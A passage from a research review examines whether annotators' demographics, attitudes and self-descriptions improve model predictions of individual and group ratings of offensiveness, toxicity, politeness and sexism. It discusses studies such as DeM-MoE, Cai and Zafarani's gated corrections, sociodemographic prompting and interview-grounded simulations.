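The most ambitious attempt to use attributes is DeM-MoE, the model by Xu and colleagues that uses attributes to choose which of its sub-networks, or experts, process a text. It works in four steps:

1. Join the vectors for the text, the annotator and the annotator's attributes into one long vector *x*.
2. Give each expert a weight with a small router, *p* = softmax(*Wx* + *b*).
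3. Keep only the two or three experts with the highest weights and add up their outputs, *h* = Σ *p*<sub>j</sub> *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*).
4. Convert *h* into a rating.

If people with degrees judge politeness in a similar way, the router can learn to send their ratings through the same expert. Training penalises the model when the router relies on one expert for everything or when the experts are too similar.

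Xu and colleagues tested DeM-MoE on the offensiveness, politeness and safety data, on the toxicity data Fleisig and colleagues used, and on new data in which 589 people rated how well doctors communicated with cancer patients. They compared it with five other systems, including Jury Learning, Deng and colleagues' vectors and Orlikowski and colleagues' Llama model. DeM-MoE had the lowest error on toxicity, whichever attribute they used to group the annotators. It also did very well on offensiveness and on the ratings of doctors, but Llama was better on safety.

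The training and test data share many annotators but no texts. The overlap in annotators is 92% for offensiveness, 91% for politeness, 87% for the ratings of doctors, 85% for safety and 40% for toxicity. The model also has a personal vector for each known annotator, so its accuracy can't be credited to attributes alone.

The model gives all new annotators the same default vector, a set of random numbers chosen once, so it can distinguish Ema from another new annotator only by their attributes. This makes it a potentially excellent test of whether what the model learns about attributes also applies to new annotators. Most of the toxicity annotators in the test are new, so the strong result on toxicity is a reason to think it does. The toxicity dataset also has about seven people per profile on average, compared with 1.5 in the offensiveness data, so the model has a better chance to learn what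 people with the same profile have in common.

But that result combines known and new annotators. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues report the two groups separately, and DeM-MoE does at least as well as the systems they compare it with for both. They averaged the predictions for all of a comment's annotators and compared this with the average of the real ratings. A model can do well on this measure by predicting the comment's average rating for every annotator. They also checked whether the spread of predicted ratings matched the real spread, but this doesn't show whether the model gave each person the right rating.

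Xu and colleagues also tried to make up for missing annotators by having a language model rate texts as people with various profiles. Adding these artificial ratings to the training data helped on offensiveness and safety but not on politeness or the ratings of doctors. Where it helped, randomly chosen profiles worked better than profiles chosen to represent different views. The benefit may therefore have come from having more ratings rather than from learning about groups missing from the data.

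### Better ways to use attributes

Several other recent papers also report gains from using annotators' attributes. *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiADEM, a model that learns a weight for each attribute. Its training penalises wrong labels and also errors in predicting how much annotators disagree about an item. On DICES, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.75. This is useful for finding divisive conversations, but how divisive a conversation is depends largely on the conversation itself, so a model can predict it well without being able to predict which side a new annotator will take.

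Shetty and colleagues' model gave the largest weights to race and age on both datasets they used. This shows that the model relied on these attributes, but not why. In a small dataset, an attribute can receive a large weight because it helps the model tell known annotators apart.

Zhang and Coltekin (2026) report in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that their learned representations of attributes outperform the usual method of joining attributes to the text. This result would support using attributes at all only if the model also beat a content-only baseline on new annotators.

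Tahaei and Bergler (2025) found that a model with attributes predicted annotators' sexism labels better than standard baselines, especially when the annotators disagreed. In *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*, Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025) found that combining attributes improved results on four tasks, but a single attribute sometimes worked best. If each attribute carried reliable information, adding more should rarely hurt.

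Some researchers avoid predicting individuals. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) propose a model that needs to know only which group an annotator belongs to, and they report better predictions of toxicity at the level of groups. A model can predict groups better and still predict individuals poorly, because averaging cancels out much of what makes each person different.

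### New people and new comments

Cai and Zafarani's *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) uses the hardest test, in which both the annotators and the comments are new. Its main dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, contains 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, with about 2.7 labels per comment. The paper measures performance with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen example labelled hateful higher than one labelled not hateful. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

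| Model | Text only | With attributes | With gated attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 87.07 | 87.22 | 87.39 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa | 86.86 | 86.75 | 87.02 |
| DeBERTa | 86.82 | 87.00 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87.05 | 87.54 | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 85.50 | 86.10 | – |

The largest gain is 0.6 points. In a thousand pairs of one hateful and one harmless example, Qwen would rank six more correctly if it were given the annotators' attributes.

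The last column shows a method that Cai and Zafarani designed to use attributes only when the text leaves room for doubt. They first train a text-only model. Then they train a second part that calculates a correction *r* from the text and the attributes, and add the correction to the text-only scores:

$$z = z_{\text{text}} + \alpha r, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{u - \tau}{T}\right)$$

Here *u* measures the text-only model's uncertainty, from 0 when it assigns all the probability to one label to 1 when it assigns every label the same probability. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, τ sets how uncertain the model must be before the correction takes effect, and *T* sets how gradually this happens.

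Suppose τ is 0.5 and *T* is 0.1. If the text-only model gives a comment a 97% chance of being labelled hateful, *u* is 0.19 and α is about 0.05, so Ema's attributes hardly matter. If the model gives it a 60% chance, *u* is 0.97 and α is 0.99, so almost the whole correction applies. This agrees with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that information about annotators matters most for texts that divide people, though they found it for known annotators.

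To find out when attributes help, Cai and Zafarani also trained a small classifier on each of 1,400 random splits of the hate-speech data, with and without attributes. The gain tended to be larger when annotators agreed more in the training data and disagreed more in the test data, though a developer can't choose how much future users will disagree. It also tended to be larger with more training data, which a developer can collect, and slightly larger when more of the test profiles appeared in training. Most of these correlations were weak, between 0.1 and 0.3 in size, when the classifier could also predict "unclear".

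On one split with favourable conditions, adding attributes raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0. When they shuffled the attributes among people, the AUC was 64.5, slightly below the text-only score. The model had therefore learned a relationship between attributes and labels that held for people who were not in its training data. On a split with unfavourable conditions, the true attributes made no difference.

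The gains were larger on the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, where the gated version of BERTweet improved from 71.6 to 75.7. Qwen gained 7.5 points, but only because it started lower, at 61.4. Even with attributes, it scored lower than BERTweet with text alone. POPQUORN has only 262 annotators, many with unique profiles. If the same people appear in training and test data, memorising their profiles could explain much of the improvement.

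### Which of these results conflict?

The table compares the tests most directly relevant to new annotators. Each row covers a test in which researchers added attributes or IDs to the text.

| Study | Were the test annotators new? | Were the test texts in training? | Was there an ID-only comparison? | What did the model predict? | Did the added information help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | All | No | Yes, for known writers | The correct answer | No test of IDs on new writers |
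| Deng and colleagues | All | Probably most | Yes | Individual labels | No |
| Orlikowski and colleagues | All | Nearly all | Yes | Individual labels | Hardly |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Probably almost none | No | Yes | Individual ratings | Attributes did, IDs didn't |
| Xu and colleagues, main test | 8% to 60% | No | Yes, with another model | Individual ratings | Yes, on most datasets |
| Xu and colleagues, appendix | All, reported separately | No | Only without the text | Average rating of each text | Not separable from the text |
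| Cai and Zafarani, hate speech | All | No | No, but shuffled attributes | Individual labels | Slightly |

The biggest apparent conflict is between Fleisig and colleagues, who found that attributes help, and Orlikowski and colleagues, who found that they don't. The results differ mostly because the two studies ran different tests. Fleisig and colleagues mainly tested on known annotators, and Orlikowski and colleagues also found that attributes help with those.

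The studies disagree about how annotator IDs affect models, not about the annotators themselves. IDs for the same data can help one model and hurt another, as the comparison with Jury Learning shows.

Cai and Zafarani found a gain for new annotators where Orlikowski and colleagues found almost none, but the difference between the two results is small. In the hate-speech test, attributes raised the F1 score by 0 to 0.7 points, depending on the model. A change that small would also count as "barely any" in the experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues. Cai and Zafarani had many more annotators to learn from, and people's backgrounds may matter more for hate speech than for emails.

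Xu and colleagues' toxicity result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Their model beat every competitor at predicting individual ratings, even though the comments and most of the test annotators were new. The advantage might come from the 40% of test annotators who were also in the training data, from better use of the text, or from attributes that carry over to new annotators when a dataset has 17,000 annotators. Reporting the individual errors for the new annotators alone, with true and with shuffled attributes, would show which explanation is right.

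## How much disagreement do demographic attributes explain, for individuals and for groups?

Attributes such as age, gender, race and education explain only a few percent of the differences between people's ratings of the same item. An effect this small hardly helps predict one person's rating, but it can shift a large group's average rating. Researchers who test predictions for individuals can therefore reach a different conclusion about these attributes from those who test predictions for groups.

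### From a group average to one person

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of groups is also true of the individuals in them. A pattern among groups can even reverse among individuals. *Mind the level*, a critique of psychological research that compares countries, gives the example of religion. People in more religious countries are less satisfied with their lives on average (a correlation of −0.50), but studies of individuals find that people who are more religious tend to be more satisfied.

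A group's average rating can also be far from its members' individual ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues give an example from the offensiveness data, a Reddit comment that attacks male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men rated it 2, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but three of the four women gave ratings at least 1.5 points away from that average.

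Groups with different averages usually still overlap a great deal. Prabhakaran and colleagues, for example, found a small racial gap in agreement with the majority label. If agreement follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Black annotator agrees with the majority less than a randomly chosen White annotator about 55% of the time, so guessing from race which of the two agrees less is only slightly more accurate than guessing at random.

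### A layer for each group

A group difference might still help a model that also has information about the individual. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) on part of the toxicity data that Fleisig and colleagues used. Their sample has 111,780 labels from 5,002 people, or about 22 each.

They started from the design that gives every annotator a separate head. Between the shared encoder and the heads, they added a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. If *g* is the group of annotator *a*, the model computes

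$$P(y \mid x, a) = \text{softmax}\big(W_a (G_g\, h(x) + c_g) + b_a\big)$$

The labels of everyone in a group train its layer, *G*<sub>g</sub> and *c*<sub>g</sub>, but only Ana's labels train Ana's head. The group layer and the head are both linear, so together they can't represent any way of labelling that a head alone couldn't. The group layer can only help by letting the model use the labels of others in a person's group to predict that person's labels. That could have been useful here, since each head had only about 17 training labels.

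For comparison, the researchers also trained a version with the same layers but with annotators shuffled among the groups. If the true groups helped only because the model had more parameters, the shuffled groups would help just as much. These are some of the macro-F1 scores on individual labels:

| Group | Annotators | Heads only | With true groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,116 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
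| Women | 2,450 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1,861 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Aged 65 or over | 119 | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| Bachelor's degree | 1,879 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| Did not finish high school | 25 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 60.2 |

The true groups made no statistically significant difference compared with either the heads alone or the shuffled groups. The largest gain in the table is for people who didn't finish high school, but there are only 25 of them and their scores varied by about five points between runs.

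All the test annotators were also in the training data, so this experiment tests whether attributes add anything once a model has some of a person's own labels. Attributes might still help with someone like Ema, who has no labels. The experiment also used only one attribute at a time, but Orlikowski and colleagues point out that being a man may mean something different depending on a person's education.

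### A few percent of the variation

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured the effect of annotator attributes without training a model to read the texts. For each of ten datasets, they fitted a linear regression that predicts a rating from the annotator's recorded attributes, with a separate intercept for each text. This divides the variation in ratings into a part associated with the attributes, a part associated with the text, and a remainder.

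| Data | Annotator's characteristics | Text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Sentiment | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues) | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Toxicity (Fleisig and colleagues' data) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |

Across the ten datasets, annotators' characteristics explain 0.5% to 10.6% of the variation. The last three rows in the table include attitudes as well as demographics, so age, gender, race and education alone would explain less. Survey answers about voting are much easier to predict from someone's background than a rating of a Reddit comment. Similar information explains 71.9% of the variation in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election.

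The regression gives each attribute the same effect on every text, so it misses differences that depend on the content, such as those Sap and colleagues found between conservatives and liberals. Hu and Collier therefore call the regression a weak baseline.

Much of the variation in these figures comes from differences between the texts, which annotators' attributes can't explain. A better measure for predicting disagreement is the share of the variation within an item that attributes explain. For offensiveness, the figures above imply that all the recorded attributes together explain about 4% of this variation (2.9 / (2.9 + 68.1)).

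Wang and colleagues directly measured how much of the variation within items each attribute explained on its own, with ratings reduced to offensive or not offensive. The most any single attribute explained was 6.2% in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. D3CODE's attributes include country and region, which may be why its figure is the highest.

Suppose a model knew exactly how the attribute that explains 6.2% affects the rating of every item. Its squared error on individual ratings would fall by 6.2%. The root-mean-square error, which is in the same units as the ratings, would be multiplied by

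$$\sqrt{1 - 0.062} \approx 0.969$$

so it would fall by about 3%. An error of 0.46 would become 0.45. For the 1.7% in DICES, the improvement would be less than 1%. Real models have to estimate the effect from limited data, so they should gain even less.

Agreement between pairs of annotators also suggests that demographics have a small effect. Two annotators gave the same label 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. Belonging to the same demographic group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

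### Three parts of a label

Wang and colleagues write annotator *j*'s label for item *i* as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij} = c(x_i) + \delta(x_i, z_j) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *y* is 1 if the annotator finds the item offensive and 0 otherwise. The baseline *c* is the share of a broad population that would find it offensive. The demographic deviation δ is how far the share among people with the annotator's profile *z* differs from *c*. The residual ε is everything else, and it averages zero among people with the same profile.

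For the comment about voting, suppose 40% of people find it offensive but 50% of people with Ema's profile do. The baseline is 0.4 and the deviation is 0.1. Ema finds the comment offensive, so her label is 1 and her residual is 0.5. Someone with the same profile who doesn't find it offensive has a label of 0 and a residual of −0.5. Knowing their profile moves the best estimate for both people from 0.4 to 0.5, which is closer to Ema's label but further from the other person's.

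The residual may include consistent differences between annotators as well as noise. If Ema is unusually strict in a way that her attributes can't predict, her strictness is part of the residual on every comment she rates, and an annotator-conditioned model could learn it from her labels.

The deviation δ also depends on the item. Wang and colleagues give the example of a post about Canadians that 43% of annotators found offensive. Being Canadian might well affect someone's reaction to this post but not to most others.

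### Why averaging makes a small effect visible

Now suppose that a model predicts the average label of *n* people instead of one person's label. Write *p* for the systematic part of a label, *c* + δ, and put a bar over a symbol to mean its average over the *n* people. The model's error is then

$$\bar{\hat y} - \bar y = (\bar{\hat y} - \bar p) - \bar\varepsilon$$

The first part is the model's mistake about the systematic part, which better information about attributes could reduce. The second part is the average residual. If the residuals average zero and are independent of the predictions, the cross term disappears when the error is squared, so the expected squared error is

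$$E[(\bar{\hat y} - \bar y)^2] = E[(\bar{\hat y} - \bar p)^2] + \text{Var}(\bar\varepsilon)$$

If the residuals are also independent of each other and each has variance σ², their variances add up, and dividing a sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*²:

$$\text{Var}(\bar\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With a residual variance of 0.2, the contribution to the squared error is 0.2 for one person and 0.2/30, or about 0.007, for the average of 30 people. Suppose that information about attributes reduces the systematic error from 0.020 to 0.015, and that this improvement is the same for any number of people:

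| People averaged | Residual | Total without attributes | Total with attributes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 8% |
| 30 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 19% |

The attributes are equally informative in every row. They seem more useful in the last row because averaging has removed nearly all the error they can't explain. Averaging doesn't help predict Ema's judgements, because her own residual is unchanged.

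The derivation also depends on the residuals being independent. If all the annotators came from one website whose users are unusually hard to offend, their residuals would tend to have the same sign and wouldn't cancel out.

How much information about attributes helps also depends on whose judgements are averaged. It should help most with groups of people who share an attribute, because averaging over them keeps what they have in common. Averaging over everybody also cancels out much of the deviation between groups, because groups stricter than the baseline balance more lenient ones. To predict the population's average, a model mainly needs an accurate baseline, which depends only on the text.

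### Better averages, but not better individual predictions

Wang and colleagues tested this on D3CODE, DICES and POPQUORN. They prompted nine language models and trained four smaller ones, each in three versions. The first version receives only the post, the second also receives the annotator's profile, and the third receives the profile and writes out how someone with that profile might react before it answers.

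Every version estimates the share of people who would find the post offensive and then gives a yes-or-no prediction for the annotator. The two versions with a profile also predict whether the annotator's group is more offended than most, less offended or about the same. For groups and the whole population, the researchers averaged the yes-or-no predictions and compared the result with the average of the real labels.

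The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive labels, so 50% is chance) and mean squared error.

| Model | Individual accuracy | Group accuracy | Population accuracy | Group error | Population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, post only | 58.7% | 63.0% | 67.3% | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Prompted, profile | 58.9% | 63.6% | 68.0% | 0.230 | 0.132 |
| Prompted, profile and reasoning | 58.8% | 63.9% | 69.0% | 0.235 | 0.128 |
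| Trained, post only | 58.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Trained, profile | 58.0% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 0.179 | 0.095 |
| Trained, profile and reasoning | 56.5% | 62.8% | 68.6% | 0.181 | 0.075 |

For individuals, profiles made almost no difference to the prompted models and made the trained ones slightly worse. The errors for groups and for the population fell in every comparison, as the derivation predicts for groups. But the largest improvement was for the population, where the deviations should mostly cancel out.

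The scoring method probably explains part of this. A model that sees only the post can't predict a split, so its average is always 0 or 1. If 40% of people find a post offensive, that model's squared error is at least 0.16. A model with profiles can answer yes for some people and no for others, so its average can be close to 0.4 even if it is wrong about which people are offended.

The results for BERT, which the researchers trained for comparison, support this explanation. A text-only BERT had a population error of 0.120 when they averaged its yes-or-no predictions, but 0.029 when they used its probabilities. Adding descriptions of the annotators to the text reduced the error from yes-or-no predictions to 0.088 but left the error from probabilities almost unchanged, at 0.030. Attributes therefore did not improve the estimate of the population's opinion when that estimate took the model's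 uncertainty into account.

Profiles did help the prompted language models estimate the baseline. They reduced the squared error in direct estimates of the share of people offended from 0.065 to about 0.050, after averaging over each post's annotators. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the models allowing better for disagreement. Without profiles, the models put the share below 10% for 37% of posts, compared with about 26% with profiles and 17% in the real data. A description of a particular person may simply lead a model to allow for differences between people.

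The models were worse at predicting how groups deviate. When they didn't write out their reasoning, they nearly always predicted no deviation. In one test, the researchers replaced a model's predicted deviation with one from a random post and had the model redo its final prediction. In three of the four cases, the random deviation led to better individual predictions than the model's own.

### Were the annotators new?

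The prompted models had not learned from any of the annotators' judgements, unless their training data included these public datasets. Their results for individuals are therefore evidence about predicting the judgements of new people. For the trained models, Wang and colleagues do not describe splitting the annotators within a dataset, so the same people may appear in both the training and test data.

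In a better test, reported in the appendix, models trained on one dataset were tested on the other two, so both the annotators and the posts were new. Individual accuracy was 57.2% from the post alone, 56.6% with profiles and 56.1% with profiles and reasoning. The population error again improved, from 0.150 with the post alone to 0.108 with profiles and 0.088 with profiles and reasoning. This is further evidence that attributes don't help to predict new individuals, though switching datasets also changes the kind of text and which attributes are available.

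Another test left one group for each attribute in D3CODE out of training, including everyone from Brazil and everyone aged 50 or over. The trained model's F1 score for individuals was almost the same for the groups it had not seen (35.2) as for the others (34.9). The scores may be similar because the model hardly used the attributes, but the test had no version that received only the post to check this. The model's population error was clearly worse for the unseen groups, at 0.122 compared with 0.070.

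### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Sociodemographic prompting means describing a person to a language model and asking for the rating that person would give, without training the model on the task. It needs no labelled data, so it avoids the problem of having too few annotators to learn from, but the model has to rely on what it has already learned about groups of people.

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* with 17 models, now long out of date. On the two datasets that recorded the annotators' real profiles, the two best models predicted individual labels slightly better when given those profiles. InstructGPT's accuracy rose from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment, while OPT-IML's rose by 3 and 4 points. But InstructGPT's 37% is no better than what Deng and colleagues got on the sentiment data by predicting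 the most common rating for everyone.

For the other five datasets, Beck and colleagues borrowed profiles from the toxicity annotators. They prompted the model with five of these profiles for each text and took the majority answer. On one hate-speech dataset, this raised OPT-IML's accuracy on the aggregated label from 80% to 85%. The profiles didn't describe that dataset's annotators, so the gain can't have come from information about them. Rewording the instructions also changed many answers. On sentiment, a paraphrase changed 35% of OPT-IML's answers with the same profiles.

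Hu and Collier found a similar problem when they prompted six large models with profiles. On toxicity, the average distance between predicted and real ratings fell by 0.22 points, but the share of variation that the predictions explained also fell slightly. The profiles seem to have moved the models' ratings closer to the usual level without improving predictions of who would rate what higher. GPT-4, the strongest of the six, got slightly worse on both measures.

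They then asked models to predict answers to 21 questions from an American election survey. The more strongly people's characteristics were related to their answers, the better the predictions were. One of the best models explained 81% as much of the variation in answers as a linear regression fitted to them. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the models' predictions often explained almost none. So the models could use people's characteristics when these were informative, but in most annotation datasets they explain less than 10% of the variation.

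### Whom the profiles help and whom they hurt

Later studies looked at groups instead of individuals. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' ratings with the average ratings of men, women, and Asian, Black and White annotators in POPQUORN. When the prompt included no demographic profile, the models' ratings of both offensiveness and politeness were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Asian or Black annotators.

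Averaging may explain part of this gap. Most annotators in POPQUORN are White, and each comment has only about nine ratings. The average for Black annotators therefore often comes from one or two people, and its residual variance is several times larger than that of the average for White annotators. A model would have larger errors for Black annotators even if it predicted both groups' typical views equally well. Sun and colleagues adjusted for differences between texts, but don't describe adjusting for the number of people in each average.

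They also asked questions such as how offensive a White person would find the text. This comparison is fairer because predictions made with and without the group's name in the prompt are tested against the same real ratings. The results were inconsistent. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black annotators found comments, but it made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at predicting their politeness ratings.

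Occhipinti and colleagues ran a larger version of this test in 2026, with 23 open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They took the probability that a model gives to each of the five ratings, rather than a single rating, and compared this distribution with the real one for each group. Their similarity score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when all the probability is at the wrong end of the scale.

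Before the researchers added any profile, the models matched White annotators best, and matched annotators with college degrees better than those with less education. They matched men and women almost equally well. The researchers then repeated the comparison with equal numbers of annotators from each group. The gaps became smaller, but the order stayed the same for instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow instructions, and for most base models, which haven't.

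Adding profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. The average effect on instruction-tuned models was close to zero, but profiles moved the models' ratings closer to those of White annotators and men, and further from those of Black annotators, Asian annotators and women.

The harm was greatest on offensiveness, where asking an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator lowered the similarity to Black annotators' real ratings by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the predicted ratings one step further from the real ones. A more detailed profile didn't solve the problem, since the loss for Black women was 0.087, the largest in the study.

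The models were often wrong about how groups differ. This table compares each group's real difference from the average offensiveness rating with the change that its profile caused in instruction-tuned models, both in points on the five-point scale:

| Group | Real difference | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
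| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |

Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. The models also predicted higher offensiveness ratings for women, although women's actual ratings were almost exactly average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles activate stereotypes. They identify instruction tuning as a possible cause because the base models didn't show this pattern of harm.

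The politeness ratings show that a better score doesn't prove a model represents a group well. Without profiles, the models rated emails as less polite than people did. Adding profiles generally raised the models' ratings, bringing them closer to people's. But for 6 of the 11 profiles, the ratings moved in the opposite direction from the group's actual difference from the average. Asian annotators, for example, rated emails as less polite than average, while the Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite.

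Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but they gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did. The correlation between a model's size and the effect of adding a profile was only 0.016. The study doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

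## Do values, attitudes and self-descriptions say more about a new annotator?

Age, gender, race and education might fail to predict Ema's labels because no description of a person helps a model predict somebody new, or because these four facts are the wrong ones to use. Ema's age and degree are weak clues to how she'll label "Only an idiot would vote for her", but a strong dislike of personal insults might be a good one.

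The evidence favours the second explanation. Models can predict a new person's judgements clearly better when they have a detailed account of what that person thinks. A developer can collect someone's questionnaire answers or old posts before they label anything, but so far these have helped little with predicting annotations. The most helpful descriptions summarise labels the person has already given.

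Researchers had good reasons to try values and attitudes as predictors. Xu and Jurgens cite studies that linked annotators' agreeableness and conscientiousness to how leniently they rate, and found that moral values affect judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. Such a link still has to hold when tested on new people.

### Attitudes to women and authority

In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 43 people in the United Kingdom label whether 1,600 posts from Gab and Reddit were sexist or misogynistic. The annotators also completed three short questionnaires, one each on authoritarianism (support for obedience, tradition and tough laws), social dominance orientation (the belief that some groups in society should rank above others) and hostile neosexism (the belief that feminists exaggerate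 women's problems and put men at a disadvantage).

Jiang and colleagues' regression implies that a typical woman with moderate scores on all three scales has about a 70% chance of labelling a post sexist. The chance falls to 33% with a high neosexism score and to 30% with a high social dominance score, but rises to 97% with a high authoritarianism score. They connect the authoritarianism result with benevolent sexism, an outwardly kind attitude that confines women to traditional roles. Gender had no significant effect after they corrected for testing several effects at once.

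These are large effects from a small and noisy sample. Annotators with very high authoritarianism scores didn't differ significantly from moderates, which is odd if the attitude itself drives the labels. Agreement among the annotators was almost zero (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02) even though they all received written guidelines, so some may have labelled carelessly. The annotator in a sample description from the paper strongly agrees both that it's great when young people defy authority and that everyone should follow the country's leaders in unity.

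To test prediction, Jiang and colleagues gave four language models descriptions that combined each annotator's demographics and attitudes. The short description gave the person's level on each scale, and the full one added every answer. These are the macro-F1 scores on individual labels after training:

| Model | Text only | Short description | Full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
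| Llama 2 | 51.9 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3 | 50.3 | 43.4 | 51.7 |
| Mistral | 59.2 | 52.6 | 41.0 |

The short description helped only FLAN-T5, and the full answers slightly helped every model except Mistral. The largest gain, 2 points, is about equal to the margin of error. These gains may not carry over to new people, because Jiang and colleagues split the posts between training and test but don't describe splitting the annotators, and the full answers are detailed enough to identify almost anyone in a group of 43.

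FLAN-T5 without training is a fairer test, because it hadn't learned from any of these annotators. The short description raised its score by 0.4 to 3.6 points, depending on whether the prompt asked about sexism, misogyny or gender-based violence. The full answers raised the score with one wording and lowered it with the other two. Since the descriptions always included demographics, the experiment can't show how much of any gain came from attitudes.

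### Questions that nearly repeat the task

One statement on the neosexism scale is "Many women interpret innocent comments and actions as sexist". Someone who agrees with it has more or less said that they will call fewer comments sexist. Sap and colleagues' scale of racist beliefs overlaps with annotators' judgements in the same way.

This overlap is a serious weakness in an explanation of disagreement. Finding that people who think women are too quick to see sexism see less of it themselves doesn't explain where either opinion comes from. For prediction, the overlap does no harm in itself, because a developer only needs the answer to be informative. But an answer this close to the task is almost a label. It may take as long to collect as a real one, and it probably won't help with a different task, such as rating politeness.

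This objection applies less to the authoritarianism scale, whose statements concern leaders, crime and premarital sex. Its link to the labels would be more interesting than the link with neosexism if it held up in a larger sample.

### Interviews and long questionnaires

Researchers have tested richer descriptions of people more thoroughly on survey answers than on text labels. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also wrote a paragraph about themselves and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

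In the 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 of the survey questions. To limit circularity, the researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with each other. They also withheld the answer the model had to predict.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
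| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics and the self-written paragraph did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer, even with a recent frontier model. The interview added nine points to the result for demographics.

Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on some participants' answers and tested it on others. It predicted 62.2% of the new participants' answers from demographics and 75.2% from their interviews and other survey answers. Both versions learned from the same number of people, so a shortage of people can't be the only reason demographics predict poorly, and the information used about each person must also matter.

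The richer descriptions didn't improve every prediction. When Park and colleagues had the participants play economic games for real money, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller benefit on new topics. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, mostly about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The model then predicted how the same people would respond in 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms and misinformation.

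They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, as a share of the response scale. Accuracy was 0.748 with all the answers, 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person. The average correlation between predicted and real responses did improve, from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with all the answers, but both figures are low.

At the other extreme, *ExpertIVS* (2026) reports that models given written accounts of people's values reproduced those people's answers to the World Values Survey with 90.8% accuracy. Leaving out demographics lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so they added little once the models had direct evidence of a person's values. However, recovering answers to a questionnaire is much easier than predicting a reaction to something new.

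These studies use different measures, so their accuracy figures aren't comparable, but together they suggest that a description of an annotator helps most when it covers subjects close to the task. An annotation project would probably learn more from asking about insults and free speech than from a general personality test. Two-hour interviews would be hard to justify, because an annotator could label a few hundred comments in that time.

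### What people reveal in old comments

Some people have already described themselves online. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) used a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They treated the 13,000 people who replied with a verdict as annotators. These annotators had given 212,000 verdicts on 21,000 conflicts and written 3.6 million other comments in the community.

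The researchers searched these other comments for four kinds of personal information: demographics, experiences, attitudes and relationships. They used a crude search for phrases such as "I am" and "I think", so "demographics" includes a statement like "I'm an omnivore". When they checked 100 comments of each kind by hand, 9 to 25 of each 100 were not clear self-disclosures.

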